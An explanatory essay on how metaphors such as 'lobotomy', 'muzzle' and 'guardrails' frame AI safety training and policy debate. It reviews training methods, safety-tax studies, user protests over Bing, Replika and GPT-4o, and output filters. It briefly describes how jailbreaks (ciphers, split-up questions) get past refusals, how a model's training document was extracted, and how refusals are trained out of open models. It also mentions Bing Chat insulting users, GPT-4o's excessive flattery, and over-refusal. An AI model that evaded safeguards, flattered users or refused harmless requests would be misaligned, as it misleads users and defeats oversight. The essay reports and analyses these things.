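# Metaphors for AI safety training and their effects on policy debate

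## What is safety training, and what do its metaphors say about it?

Safety training is the further training of an AI model so that it refuses some requests and behaves as its developer intends. Nearly all developers of leading models do it. Critics say that the developer has lobotomised, muzzled or censored the model, while supporters speak of guardrails or of bringing the model up well. Each of these metaphors implies something about who suffers, who is to blame and what should be done. Politicians, officials and journalists also use them when they argue over rules for AI. Whether the metaphors change opinions or laws is a separate question that can be partly answered by measurement.

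### How a developer shapes a model's answers

A language model is a neural network, a program that produces text using billions of numbers called weights, which set the strength of the network's connections. Developers can change the model itself by changing its weights, or they can leave the weights alone and change what surrounds them. Public debate often fails to distinguish the two. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to grow a dangerous virus and spread it as a weapon.

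The weights first take shape in pretraining. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than a hundred independent experts, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has a broad store of information but no particular way of behaving. Given the request for the virus, a base model would continue the text in whatever way its training data made likely, perhaps with a recipe, a forum argument about the recipe, or more questions of the same sort. Some safety work can begin during pretraining. If the developer removes virology papers from the data, the model has less to draw on, though such filtering is costly and makes mistakes.

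Next the developer fine-tunes the base model on sample conversations, which people write or another model generates. This training shifts the weights until the model's replies resemble the samples. Some samples pair a request much like the one for the virus with a refusal.

The model is next trained on ratings. It produces several replies to a request, human raters mark the ones they prefer, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make replies of that kind more likely. Engineers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback. A refusal scores higher than a reply that supplies the recipe. AI models can also do the rating. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is a long statement of the values that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wants Claude to have. Anthropic uses it during training to generate example conversations and to rank responses,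 according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (2026). Its absolute prohibitions include helping with biological weapons, as Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*.

Developers use training on ratings to make a model helpful as well as to produce refusals. The training also has unintended side effects, because human approval is an imperfect measure of good behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists flattery of the user among them. One therefore cannot identify a separate "safety" component in the finished weights and imagine the model without it.

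A trained refusal also does not prove that the knowledge is gone. Users have found many jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals, and one initiative collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Our user might put the request in cipher, or split it into small, innocent-looking questions. If the model then writes the recipe, it was able to do so all along. Developers respond by training on known attacks, and attackers find new ones. Researchers are also working on "unlearning", a form of training that suppresses the dangerous ability itself. So far it is fragile, and the model loses some legitimate uses of the same knowledge.

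This training happens before the user arrives. When the user types the request, the model receives it together with a system prompt, a set of written instructions that the developer or a client company places before the conversation. The system prompt may include an instruction to decline questions about weapons. That instruction doesn't change the weights, and it no longer applies if someone deletes it. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, reports that late in 2025 a user named Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about Claude's values that was not in its system prompt. Anthropic confirmed that it had used the document in training. The model could reproduce it because training had left it in the weights.

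An output filter is separate software that checks or blocks a model's inputs or outputs. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes filters of this kind, which are smaller AI systems that detect risky biology requests to the company's model Fable 5. When one of them detects the request for the virus, the system sends it to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Anthropic concedes that the filters have a downside for users but argues that this is justified because misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

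A company can restrict a product without altering the model inside it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the technical report on that model, Fable 5 has the same underlying weights as Mythos 5, a version reserved for vetted partners, and only the added safeguards differ. Anthropic also found that Fable 5 scored about as well as Mythos 5 when the filters were not triggered, and about as well as an older model, Opus 4.8, when they were. The company also released the next version in two forms, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

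The last measure is the terms of use, which forbid requests like this one. A company that monitors its service can close the account of a user who makes them. This may stop a persistent offender whom the other measures missed, but it may also shut out people who probe models for legitimate safety research.

Pretraining, fine-tuning on examples and training on ratings change the model's weights, while system prompts, output filters and terms of use do not. Anyone can download an open-weight model. The download includes the effects of training but not the company's filters or account rules, and a user with some skill can remove the model's refusals with further training.

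### Metaphor, entailment and frame

The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson made metaphor a subject for the study of thought as well as of poetry. In *Metaphors We Live By*, they write that its essence is "understanding and experiencing one kind of thing in terms of another". Their best-known example is argument as war, in which people attack positions, defend claims, and win or lose. They suggest that people in a culture that saw argument as a dance would go about it so differently that outsiders might not recognise it as arguing.

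In a metaphor, the target is the thing being described, and the source is the thing whose terms are used to describe it. *The Contemporary Theory of Metaphor* (Lakoff, 1993) uses the example of love as a journey. The lovers correspond to travellers, the relationship to their vehicle, and their common goals to the destination. When one of them says "we're stuck", the source supplies the choices that come to mind, which are those of people in a stalled car: get it moving again, sit in it, or get out.

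A conclusion that a metaphor carries over in this way is called an entailment. Lakoff and Johnson's *The Metaphorical Structure of the Human Conceptual System* (1980) gives the example of time as money. Money is a limited resource and limited resources are valuable, so time too becomes something to budget, waste or invest. Calling safety training a lobotomy likewise implies that there is a patient and a surgeon and that the damage is permanent, even if nobody says so. Lakoff and Johnson add that every metaphor highlights some aspects of its target and hides others, usually more than it highlights. They also argue that people need several inconsistent metaphors to understand anything abstract, so on their account a writer may call the same training a muzzle on one page and an upbringing on the next without being confused.

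Lakoff and Johnson drew their conclusions mainly from the expressions people use. The fact that English speakers talk of winning arguments is better evidence about English than about whether the phrase makes anyone more combative. To find out whether a metaphor changes opinions, researchers have to vary the metaphor and ask people what they think.

A frame is a broader notion, from the study of political communication. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) says that a writer frames a subject by selecting certain sides of it and making them stand out, so that the text favours one view of what the problem is, what caused it, who deserves blame or what would cure it. American news that used the "cold war" frame, for example, presented civil wars abroad as the problem and communist rebels as the cause, condemned the rebels' atheistic aggression, and offered support for the other side as the cure. A frame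 need not contain a metaphor. Entman cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on a disease that threatens 600 people. When a programme was said to "save" 200 of them, 72 per cent of subjects chose it over a gamble, but when the same programme was said to leave 400 dead, 22 per cent did. Researchers call a change in opinion caused by the way an issue is presented a framing effect.

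Entman also argues that frames work by omission as much as by emphasis, and that a frame in a text does not necessarily influence readers, who bring their own beliefs. Both points apply to the debate over safety training.

### Seven words for one practice

The table applies Entman's questions to seven common words. The entries are based on what the words ordinarily mean when applied to a model, though a given speaker may intend less.

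| Word | Who acts | Who is harmed | What is lost | What remedy follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobotomy | A surgeon (the developer) | The patient (the model), then everyone who relies on its mind | Intelligence and personality, for good | Do not operate; release the model as it was |
| Muzzle | An owner | The animal, and those who wanted to hear it | Its voice, while its abilities stay whole | Take the muzzle off |
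| Leash | A keeper | The animal, slightly; bystanders, if the leash slips | Freedom of movement | Lengthen it, or hold it tighter |
| Censorship | An authority, public or private | The speaker and the audience | Information and opinions | Forbid the censor to act, or make the cuts public |
| Guardrails | A road builder | Nobody; they protect travellers | Nothing that a careful driver wants | Build more, and maintain them |
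| Brakes | A driver | Nobody, unless the car is in a race | Speed | Brake harder, or ease off |
| Upbringing | A parent | The child, and later other people, if the parent does it badly | The other characters the child might have had | Raise it better, and give it freedom as it matures |

"Lobotomy" and "upbringing" describe a change in the model itself, so they fit training. A muzzle, leash or guardrail stays outside the thing it restrains, much as an output filter does. Speakers usually ignore this difference, calling a filter a lobotomy and trained refusals guardrails, so the remedy a metaphor suggests may not work on the technique being described. Removing a filter can take an afternoon, but "taking the muzzle off" a model whose refusals are in its weights means training it again.

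The metaphors also differ in how many parts of Entman's scheme they cover. "Censorship" implies a culprit, a victim, a moral judgment and a remedy. "Guardrails" implies no culprit, and someone who objects to guardrails seems to favour accidents. Both sides can use "leash" and "brakes", since people who fear AI want them applied more firmly and people who fear delay want them eased.

Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, liken shaping the model to raising a child, and describe their constitution for it as "less like a cage and more like a trellis". They also say where the comparison fails, since the company has much greater influence over Claude than a parent has over a child, and a commercial interest in how Claude turns out. Rozenshtein (2026) took up the theme in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*, published on the legal site Lawfare. Askell and colleagues deserve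 credit for their candour, but a firm that trains models still has reason to prefer a word that makes training sound like care.

### How a metaphor can reach policy

The fullest survey of how such comparisons might affect law is *AI is Like…*, by Matthijs Maas, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI. It distinguishes five ways this could happen and illustrates them mostly with technologies that predate current AI systems.

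A metaphor can affect innovation by drawing engineers and money to an idea. In the early 2000s, after General Motors abruptly cancelled its electric car, the EV1, describing the electric vehicle as a "computer on wheels" helped keep engineers interested in the technology. A metaphor can also influence who studies a technology's impact. When scholars compared software code to legal text, they gave lawyers a reason to examine what code does to people, and some tools for doing so. Metaphors can affect the political agenda too. Campaigners against blinding lasers and landmines emphasized the gruesome injuries these weapons cause, which helped their efforts to win bans.

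The remaining two routes are closer to lawmaking. First, a comparison can determine which dangers policymakers look for when they take up an issue. Early debates on nanotechnology, for example, relied heavily on comparisons with asbestos and genetically modified organisms. Second, judges compare new things with familiar ones. When American courts ruled on claims of censorship by search engines in the mid-2000s, they tended to treat search results like a newspaper's editorials. Under that analogy, a company that leaves something out of its results looks like an editor making a choice.

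These cases are only suggestive. Maas gathers them from other scholars' arguments, and we can't know what engineers or judges would have done if they had used a different word. Maas also reports that the appeal to gruesome injury, which worked against lasers and landmines, did less for the campaign against "killer robots", and cites an experiment in which describing crime as a beast or as a virus shifted people's preferred policies without overturning them.

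Writers disagree about what to do with misleading metaphors. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, wants regulators to dismantle the mythological language around AI. Calling a chatbot's error a "hallucination", for instance, implies a mind that normally perceives the truth. But Sinha also objects to "neural networks" and "learn", and by that standard "training" and "reward" would have to go too, leaving engineers without much of their basic vocabulary. Maas accepts that analogies are hard to avoid and holds that none is strictly wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That view is too lenient towards some of the seven words. Calling safety training a "lobotomy", for example, implies that it destroys abilities, and that claim can be tested.

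Maas also lists 55 analogies in current use, among them brain, alien, black box, tool, weapon and "the new electricity". Nearly all of them describe what AI is, how it works, or what it is good or bad for, whereas lobotomy, muzzle and guardrails describe what someone does to it. Metaphors for the treatment still presuppose something about the thing treated. A lobotomy requires a brain, and a muzzle or leash requires an animal. Maas includes protection from abuse among the concerns associated with the animal analogy. Upbringing requires a child and censorship a speaker, while guardrails and brakes require only a vehicle. A person who complains that a company has muzzled its chatbot is therefore taking a position on what a chatbot is, usually without arguing for it.

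## Does safety training damage or silence a model, as "lobotomy" and "muzzle" suggest?

### The Bing, Replika and GPT-4o protests

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, using technology from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Within days testers were sharing conversations in which Bing Chat insulted them, professed its love or insisted that its name was Sydney, an early code name. On 15 February Microsoft said the chatbot could become confused in conversations of 15 messages or more, according to TweakTown's *Microsoft 'neutered' Bing Chat after its AI threatened to carry out revenge*. That Friday the company limited testers to 50 messages a day and five per conversation, and stopped Bing Chat from discussing itself, according to Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness*.

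Benj Edwards covered the reaction for the technology site Ars Technica under the headline "Microsoft 'lobotomized' AI-powered Bing Chat, and its fans aren't happy", which Futurism repeated. Gizmodo's *Mourn the Death of Sydney, Microsoft's Lobotomized AI* used the word without quotation marks.

It isn't clear that Microsoft had altered the model at all. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft had curbed the emotional replies mostly by limiting the length and time of conversations, which ordinary software outside the model can do. Microsoft did not explain how it stopped Bing Chat from discussing itself. It could have used a new line in the system prompt, a filter or further training. Windows Latest (2023) found the chatbot "very dumbed down" and missing some features, but could not establish what had changed. *Bing Unbound* notes that Microsoft soon raised the limits to six messages a conversation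 and 60 conversations a day, whereas a lobotomy cannot be partly reversed. Still, the users were right that they had lost something. Microsoft said the odd behaviour came out in long conversations, so a cap on length could have made Sydney disappear without any change to the weights.

Replika is an app that gives each user an AI companion, and about half of its users treated theirs as a romantic partner. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content on the app. The company tightened its age checks and removed erotic role play for all users worldwide. Companions that used to flirt now replied "let's change the subject". *Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Using Large Language Model-based Conversational Agents* (2023) reports that users wrote that the update had made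 their companions seem "lobotomized". On 24 March, the company offered to restore the old companions for anyone who had joined before February.

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) measured the reaction in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, using 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the update to about 141 a day after it. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13 to 0.65 per cent of the posts in each period. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), which argues that AI systems can gain moral standing through people's relationships with them, cites this fivefold rise in the share of posts as evidence of severe consequences. But the counts are small, and upset people post more than contented ones.

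De Freitas and colleagues concede that the forum data can't establish cause, so they also ran experiments. In one, 320 users of companion apps imagined an update. Those whose companion became cold rated their mourning at 51 out of 100, against 8 for those whose companion stayed the same. The rating fell to 39 when users had the option to restore the old companion. In another experiment, the imagined update improved the companion, letting it talk to thousands of people and be in love with hundreds of them at once. Participants agreed that it was technically more capable, but they still rated their mourning at 40, against 14 in the comparison group. A user's grief is therefore poor evidence that a model has lost any ability.

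The largest protest was over GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model from May 2024. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users, then restored it as an option within days. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, traces what followed. In September OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch models mid-conversation when the subject was sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had chosen. On 13 February 2026 OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

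In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a different model, GPT-5, and removed nothing from GPT-4o itself. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) records that some users called GPT-5 "neutered", but the protesters who spoke of a death came closer to describing the change. One told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) examined 1,482 posts from 381 accounts in the first days of the protest. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work. Users also objected to having no say. Half of the 31 posts that described the change in terms such as "forced" claimed a right of some kind, compared with 15 per cent of posts with little or no such language.

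Many protesters said that the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this with 14 scripted conversations on painful subjects. The researchers ran each one five times with GPT-4o and with two later models, and an AI judge scored the 2,100 replies. There was no real difference in empathy between GPT-4o, which averaged 8.73 out of 10, and GPT-5-mini, which averaged 8.83. GPT-5-mini was better at detecting danger. In a conversation with a minor who self-harmed, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for crisis detection in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. But GPT-5-mini was also more likely to give advice that should come from a professional. The study is limited because GPT-5-mini is smaller than the full GPT-5, AI judges have biases, and a ten-turn script can't reproduce months of familiarity. Still, it gives some reason to doubt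 that users can tell from the feel of a conversation which quality has changed.

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 disruptions on 19 platforms. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts on Reddit rose as soon as a change took effect, and several of these rose more when the company had removed the features that sustained the relationship. However, the study included only changes that eliminated a service or companion altogether or had already provoked a documented backlash, so its figures don't measure how often updates cause distress. Some of the changes were also not arbitrary. Character.AI, another companion service, barred users under 18 from open-ended chat in late 2025, under legal and regulatory pressure after the suicide of a 14-year-old user.

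Users rarely know what a company has done to a chatbot. In *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romance with AI, one user asked, "Was the filter reinforced this month?" Others blamed shorter or shallower replies on a new model or tighter censorship, often with no way to tell which. Users can report that a chatbot has changed, but someone has to test the same model before and after training to find out whether the training damaged it.

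### What training costs in ability

Researchers call any loss of ability that a model suffers from safety training an alignment tax, or safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Let θ₀ be the model's weights before safety training, θ its weights afterwards, and J its performance on reasoning problems. The change is

Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀).

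The tax is the size of the drop when Δ is negative, and zero otherwise. Calling safety training a lobotomy amounts to predicting a large negative Δ.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) includes an early comparison of a model's exam scores before and after training on human ratings. On the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, GPT-4 averaged 73.7 per cent before the training and 74.0 per cent after it. Individual scores moved in both directions. They rose from 57.5 to 67.5 per cent on the quantitative part of the GRE, an American test for graduate school, and from 51.7 to 63.3 on a chemistry contest. On the SAT, a test for college applicants, they fell from 91.4 to 86.2 in mathematics and from 90.9 to 84.1 in writing. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, since a single exam has few questions. OpenAI also warned that written answers would not allow a fair comparison, because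 the trained model was better at following instructions. The training taught GPT-4 both to be helpful and to refuse, so the scores can't isolate the effect of the safety part.

GPT-4 got worse at estimating its own accuracy after it was trained on ratings. A well-calibrated model is right about 70 per cent of the time when it gives an answer a probability of 70 per cent. Base models are often well calibrated and may lose this when developers train them on ratings, according to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the method. GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy closely before the training and less closely afterwards. This loss of calibration is damage, though probably not the kind that people who mourned Sydney meant.

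A better-known example comes from *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), a paper by Microsoft researchers who had early access to GPT-4. They repeatedly asked it to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for describing diagrams in code, and the drawings improved as OpenAI developed the model. Sébastien Bubeck, the first author, said in a talk about the paper that the unicorns got worse once OpenAI began to train the model for safety. This suggests that safety training can make a model worse at some tasks. It doesn't show how much worse, because the evidence is limited to one prompt and the successive versions of GPT-4 may have differed in other ways.

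Other studies from that period found that models got worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering after training on ratings. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the best remedy in one such study was merging, which combines the weights of different versions of a model, though a slight loss remained.

The strongest evidence for the "lobotomy" metaphor comes from *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started with s1.1-32B, an open-weight model that others had already trained to reason. They trained it separately on two datasets, each pairing 1,000 harmful questions with safe answers, and went through each set five times. DirectRefusal, which they compiled, puts the same short piece of reasoning before every refusal, while SafeChain, which another group created, uses long reasoning.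 They then tested both trained models on mathematics and science problems, and on 1,000 harmful questions that were not in the training data.

| Version of the model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

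DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before its reasoning training. SafeChain weakened reasoning far less but also prevented fewer harmful answers. The loss of accuracy also varied between models. In a reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1, SafeChain reduced accuracy on the science test by only one percentage point, although harmful answers fell only from 50.7 to 42.1 per cent. In a third model, it reduced accuracy by eight points and did not reduce harmful answers at all.

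It is unclear whether DirectRefusal destroyed the model's ability to reason or only taught the model not to use it. All the examples contained the same brief reasoning, so the model may have learned to think briefly about everything, even algebra. Huang and colleagues did not test whether a little more training on reasoning would restore the ability. They also did the safety training as a last stage, with no mathematics mixed in. By contrast, DeepSeek's account of R1's training describes a final stage meant to improve helpfulness and harmlessness while also refining the model's reasoning.

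The table also shows that reasoning training raised the share of harmful answers from 16.7 to 60.4 per cent. People don't usually call this loss of safety a lobotomy, but further training of any kind can erode what a network learned earlier, whether that is how to do algebra or how to avoid harmful answers.

Engineers have since looked for safety training methods that do less harm to reasoning. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews several, such as using shorter reasoning in the safety examples, or freezing the weights that matter most for reasoning while the rest of the model learns to refuse. Huang and colleagues had guessed that safety examples would do less harm if they resembled what the model already writes. *SAVeR²* instead starts by training the model to reason about safety, then selects examples of moderate difficulty,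 and finally rewards the model for outputs that meet checkable criteria. This is meant to keep Δ from falling below zero.

Most of this research uses open-weight models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, which could lose more or less capability from safety training. The experiments do show that the loss depends on the training method. It has ranged from about nothing to half of a model's reasoning score, so "lobotomy" describes the worst results fairly well but is a poor description of the rest.

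### Sameness and needless refusals

Lobotomies often left patients' intelligence test scores much the same but reduced their initiative and emotional range. Critics who use the word about chatbots sometimes mean a similar dullness, and they have better evidence for that claim. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023) compared models trained only on sample answers with models also trained on ratings. Training on ratings helped the models handle unfamiliar prompts but made their answers markedly less varied. This is to be expected, because the method makes highly rated kinds of reply more likely and all others less likely.

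Whether the loss matters depends on what one counts. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) counts only usable answers. Because so many of the base models' answers were unusable, models trained on ratings produced a wider range of meanings by this measure, though in more uniform wording. Researchers have not settled the matter. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) concerns models that collapse onto a default perspective and become harder to steer towards others within a conversation.

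Safety training only partly explains why a model's answers sound alike. Raters who prefer polite, well-organised answers to harmless questions narrow the model's range just as raters who prefer refusals do. A developer that removed every refusal from its training and kept the rest would probably still have a rather bland model.

A model may refuse a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, a problem that researchers call over-refusal. Röttger and colleagues built a test for it, *XSTest* (2023), with questions such as how to kill a Python process, which only means stopping a program. People who call refusals political censorship object instead to a model withholding opinions.

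The tests that developers use to measure safety can encourage over-refusal. Huang and colleagues illustrate their results with a question asking what the "f word" is in Spanish. They class the question as harmful and count a correct answer as a safety violation, although any good dictionary would give one. If a test contains enough questions like this, a model can improve its safety score by refusing questions it should answer. Such refusals may account for some of DirectRefusal's reduction in harmful answers to 0.8 per cent.

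Developers can make a model safer without making it more reticent. Some researchers covered in the 2026 review train models on deliberately difficult examples so that the models refuse more harmful questions and fewer harmless ones. In Keeman and Keeman's conversations, the later models were more willing than GPT-4o to offer advice, sometimes too willing, which is evidence against the view that each new generation of models says less than the last.

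### Is there an intact speaker behind the muzzle?

Critics often call safety training both a "lobotomy" and a "muzzle", but the metaphors conflict, because a muzzle restrains an animal without damaging it. For dangerous knowledge, the evidence favours "muzzle", since jailbreaks can still draw that knowledge out of a trained model.

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues compared how safety-trained models and their base versions respond to harmful requests. The two differed mainly over the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of a reply, and the probabilities they assigned to later tokens were much more alike. The usual training therefore mostly changes how an answer begins. After an opening such as "I can't help with that", either model would naturally continue with a refusal.

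A safeguard so close to the surface is fragile, and Qi and colleagues argue for training that goes deeper. As developers get better at removing dangerous abilities, their work will look less like a muzzle and more like surgery. Someone who objects to lobotomy on principle would then have to object to removing a model's knowledge of how to spread a virus, and that objection is harder to justify than the defence of Sydney.

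"Muzzle" is misleading because a muzzled dog already wants to bite or bark, whereas a base model has no settled message to deliver. Training and instructions largely create the consistent character that people imagine behind the muzzle. Even Sydney's name came from Microsoft. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o so flattering that the company withdrew the update, and it would be hard to say which version was speaking freely.

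The muzzle metaphor does suit measures that leave the weights unchanged, such as Microsoft's cap on messages and ChatGPT's practice of switching models when a conversation turns emotional. The company can lift these restrictions, and the old behaviour returns. Replika's companions also came back, but that does not prove that the company had only muzzled them. Unlike a lobotomy, even drastic retraining can be reversed if the developer keeps a copy of the old weights. In either case, users can't restore the old behaviour unless the company agrees.

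### The model as a victim

Some people who call safety training a "lobotomy" or a "muzzle" mean that the developer has wronged the model itself. Philosophers discuss this as a question of AI welfare, which concerns whether things can go well or badly for an AI system.

In *Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?* (2025), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims note that safety researchers' practices include confining AI systems, deceiving them in tests, watching them, altering them and shutting them down. Doing these things to a human or an animal would require a good justification, and Long, Sebo and Sims argue that the same holds for AI systems if there is a realistic chance that some of them have welfare. They conclude that the tension between safety and welfare is moderately strong and that people should look for ways to reduce it, but not that safety training should stop.

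In *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, Veit argues that welfare requires consciousness, against philosophers who think an AI agent could have welfare without it. If Veit is right, altering a model that isn't conscious can't harm it, even if the procedure sounds like brain surgery. This narrows the dispute but doesn't end it, because nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in a machine, and the argument made by Long, Sebo and Sims requires only a realistic chance that the model has welfare.

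Another reply is that even if models can be harmed, making them safe need not harm them. *Understand, align, cooperate* calls the choice between protecting people and protecting AI systems a false one, since many of the best measures would do both, though it admits that real tensions exist. Training seems a good example. On this view, if models have welfare at all, training is kinder to them than restraint, because a model whose aims agree with what people ask of it needs less confinement and surveillance than one whose aims conflict with theirs.

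The reply that a trained model does not mind its training is weak, because we would not excuse lobotomizing a person on the ground that the patient no longer minded. The comparison is persuasive when a developer retrains a model that already has stable preferences and would resist the change. It is much less persuasive at the start, when the model has no settled character to override. Someone must then give it one character or another, and leaving that to the accidents of the pretraining data is also a choice. A critic can still object to creating a being that is content to serve, but "lobotomy" is the wrong word for creating one.

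*Alignment Is Not Enough* looks for moral standing in relationships instead of inside the machine. It cites a study of 582 Reddit posts in which Replika users felt that their companion had needs and emotions that they had to attend to. This is evidence about the users, who can be mistaken about what a companion feels, especially when they are strongly attached to it. But the relationship can give a company duties to the user even if the companion feels nothing. De Freitas and colleagues measured distress in users, and an option to restore the old companion relieved part of it.

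## Why did "guardrails" become the usual word for AI safety measures?

Developers, politicians and many critics of the AI industry use "guardrails" for safety measures such as trained refusals, output filters, company policies and laws. Coglianese and Crum (2025) write in *Leashes, not guardrails* that the word has spread to "virtually any proposal for AI governance". They quote Senator Elizabeth Warren's "we need guardrails" and Senator Chuck Schumer's call for "government-imposed guardrails".

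### From roads to politics to software

Merriam-Webster dates the word "guardrail" to 1860 at the latest and still defines it only as a physical barrier, especially one at the edge of a highway. Yet all four recent examples in the entry in June 2026 were figurative. One was about "institutional guardrails" on government spending in Indonesia, and another was about Anthropic releasing Fable 5 with a "strict set of guardrails."

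The word's political sense came before its AI sense. In *How Democracies Die* (2018), the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt called norms "the soft guardrails of democracy". In a passage that LitCharts quotes, they compared Donald Trump to a reckless driver who had scraped the guardrails without breaking through them. In this metaphor, guardrails restrain a person in power. Coglianese and Crum note that scholars had also begun to use the word for regulation in other fields.

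In April 2023 the chip company Nvidia used the word "guardrails" in the name of a product, NeMo Guardrails, which is free software that companies can add to a chatbot. Cohen's *Right on Track*, the launch announcement, described three kinds of guardrails. Topical guardrails might keep a customer service assistant from answering questions about the weather. Safety guardrails filter out unwanted language and limit the chatbot to credible sources, and security guardrails let it connect only to outside programs known to be safe.

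Nvidia's writers mixed road and railway metaphors. Cohen wrote of apps "veering off" and of keeping them "on track". *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023), the technical paper on the software, shortens the word to "rails" and includes "following a predefined dialogue path" among their uses. A highway guardrail leaves the driver free to choose a lane and an exit, whereas a railway line fixes the train's route. A company that scripts its chatbot's conversations is also fixing the route, which is much more control than most people have in mind when they hear "guardrail".

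Not everyone accepted the name. Gizmodo's *Nvidia Open Sources Universal ‘Guardrails’ to Keep Those Dumb AIs in Line* called the software "a kind of one-size-fits-all censorship bot". The article attributed that description to Nvidia, but the phrase does not appear in Cohen's announcement.

We can only infer why the word became standard. It probably helped that politicians already knew it from arguments about democracy, that engineers could buy or download tools called guardrails, and that it let people ask for restraint without accusing anybody. Engineers used the word broadly from the start, both for training that changes a model and for controls placed around it. Rebedea and colleagues, for example, distinguish rails "embedded" in a model by training from "programmable" rails, which operate while the chatbot is running.

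### How well the comparison fits

A road guardrail stands outside the car, acts only at the edge of the road, and doesn't change the car's engine or speed. Output filters, such as those that separate Fable 5 from Mythos 5, work in a fairly similar way. Safety training is a poor match because it alters the model itself, and in the worst of the "safety tax" results, the model lost much of its capability.

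| A road guardrail | An output filter | Safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Stands outside the car | Runs as separate software | Changes the model's weights |
| Touches only cars that reach the edge | Checks every message, and intervenes in some | Can affect any answer |
| Leaves the engine alone | Leaves the model's abilities alone, but may withhold them | May reduce some abilities |
| Stays up when the car changes hands | Stays behind when someone downloads the model | Goes with the model, though further training can undo it |

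Using "guardrails" for both filters and trained refusals leads to mistakes. In *Locked Down*, Leicht warns that people can train "classifier-based guardrails" out of open models. But a classifier of this kind is a filter, and further training removes trained refusals, not filters. Leicht's conclusion that such safeguards won't hold on open models is still correct, but a legislator who wanted to fix the problem would need to know which safeguard had failed.

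Even a filter has drawbacks that the guardrail comparison leaves out. NeMo Guardrails sits between the user and the chatbot. It first uses a language model to check whether the user's message looks like an attempt at misuse. If the message passes, the chatbot writes a reply, which the user sees only if a second check finds it legal, ethical and harmless. The checker is itself a safety-trained model, so this external barrier relies partly on the training it supplements. Rebedea and colleagues advise developers to use the filter and safety training together.

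They tested the checks with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, on equal numbers of harmful and helpful requests. The system blocked 93 per cent of the harmful requests without the checks and close to 99 per cent with them, but with the checks it also blocked 2 per cent of the helpful ones. Harmful requests are rare in ordinary use. If 100 requests in 100,000 were harmful, the checks would stop about six more of them, while the system would turn away about 2,000 harmless requests, some of which the model might have refused anyway. That may well be justified if the six concern biological weapons, but not if they concern swear words. A road guardrail never stops a careful driver in the middle of the lane, so people who think of filters as guardrails are unlikely to ask how many harmless requests are blocked.

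They are also unlikely to ask who decided where the edge is. Somebody has to choose which requests a chatbot should refuse, whereas a guardrail on a road marks a cliff that is already there. Rebedea and colleagues picked the prompts that raters had scored as most harmful, so their test contained few of the borderline cases in which that choice is difficult. Nearly everyone would agree that a chatbot should refuse to give instructions on spreading a virus. But a company that stops its customer service assistant from discussing the weather is keeping its product on topic, not preventing harm. Governments can take part in the choice as well, though a user who runs into a filter would not learn that from it. Leicht reports that Anthropic had to explain its filters to the US administration, over "agonising rounds of negotiation", before it could release Fable 5.

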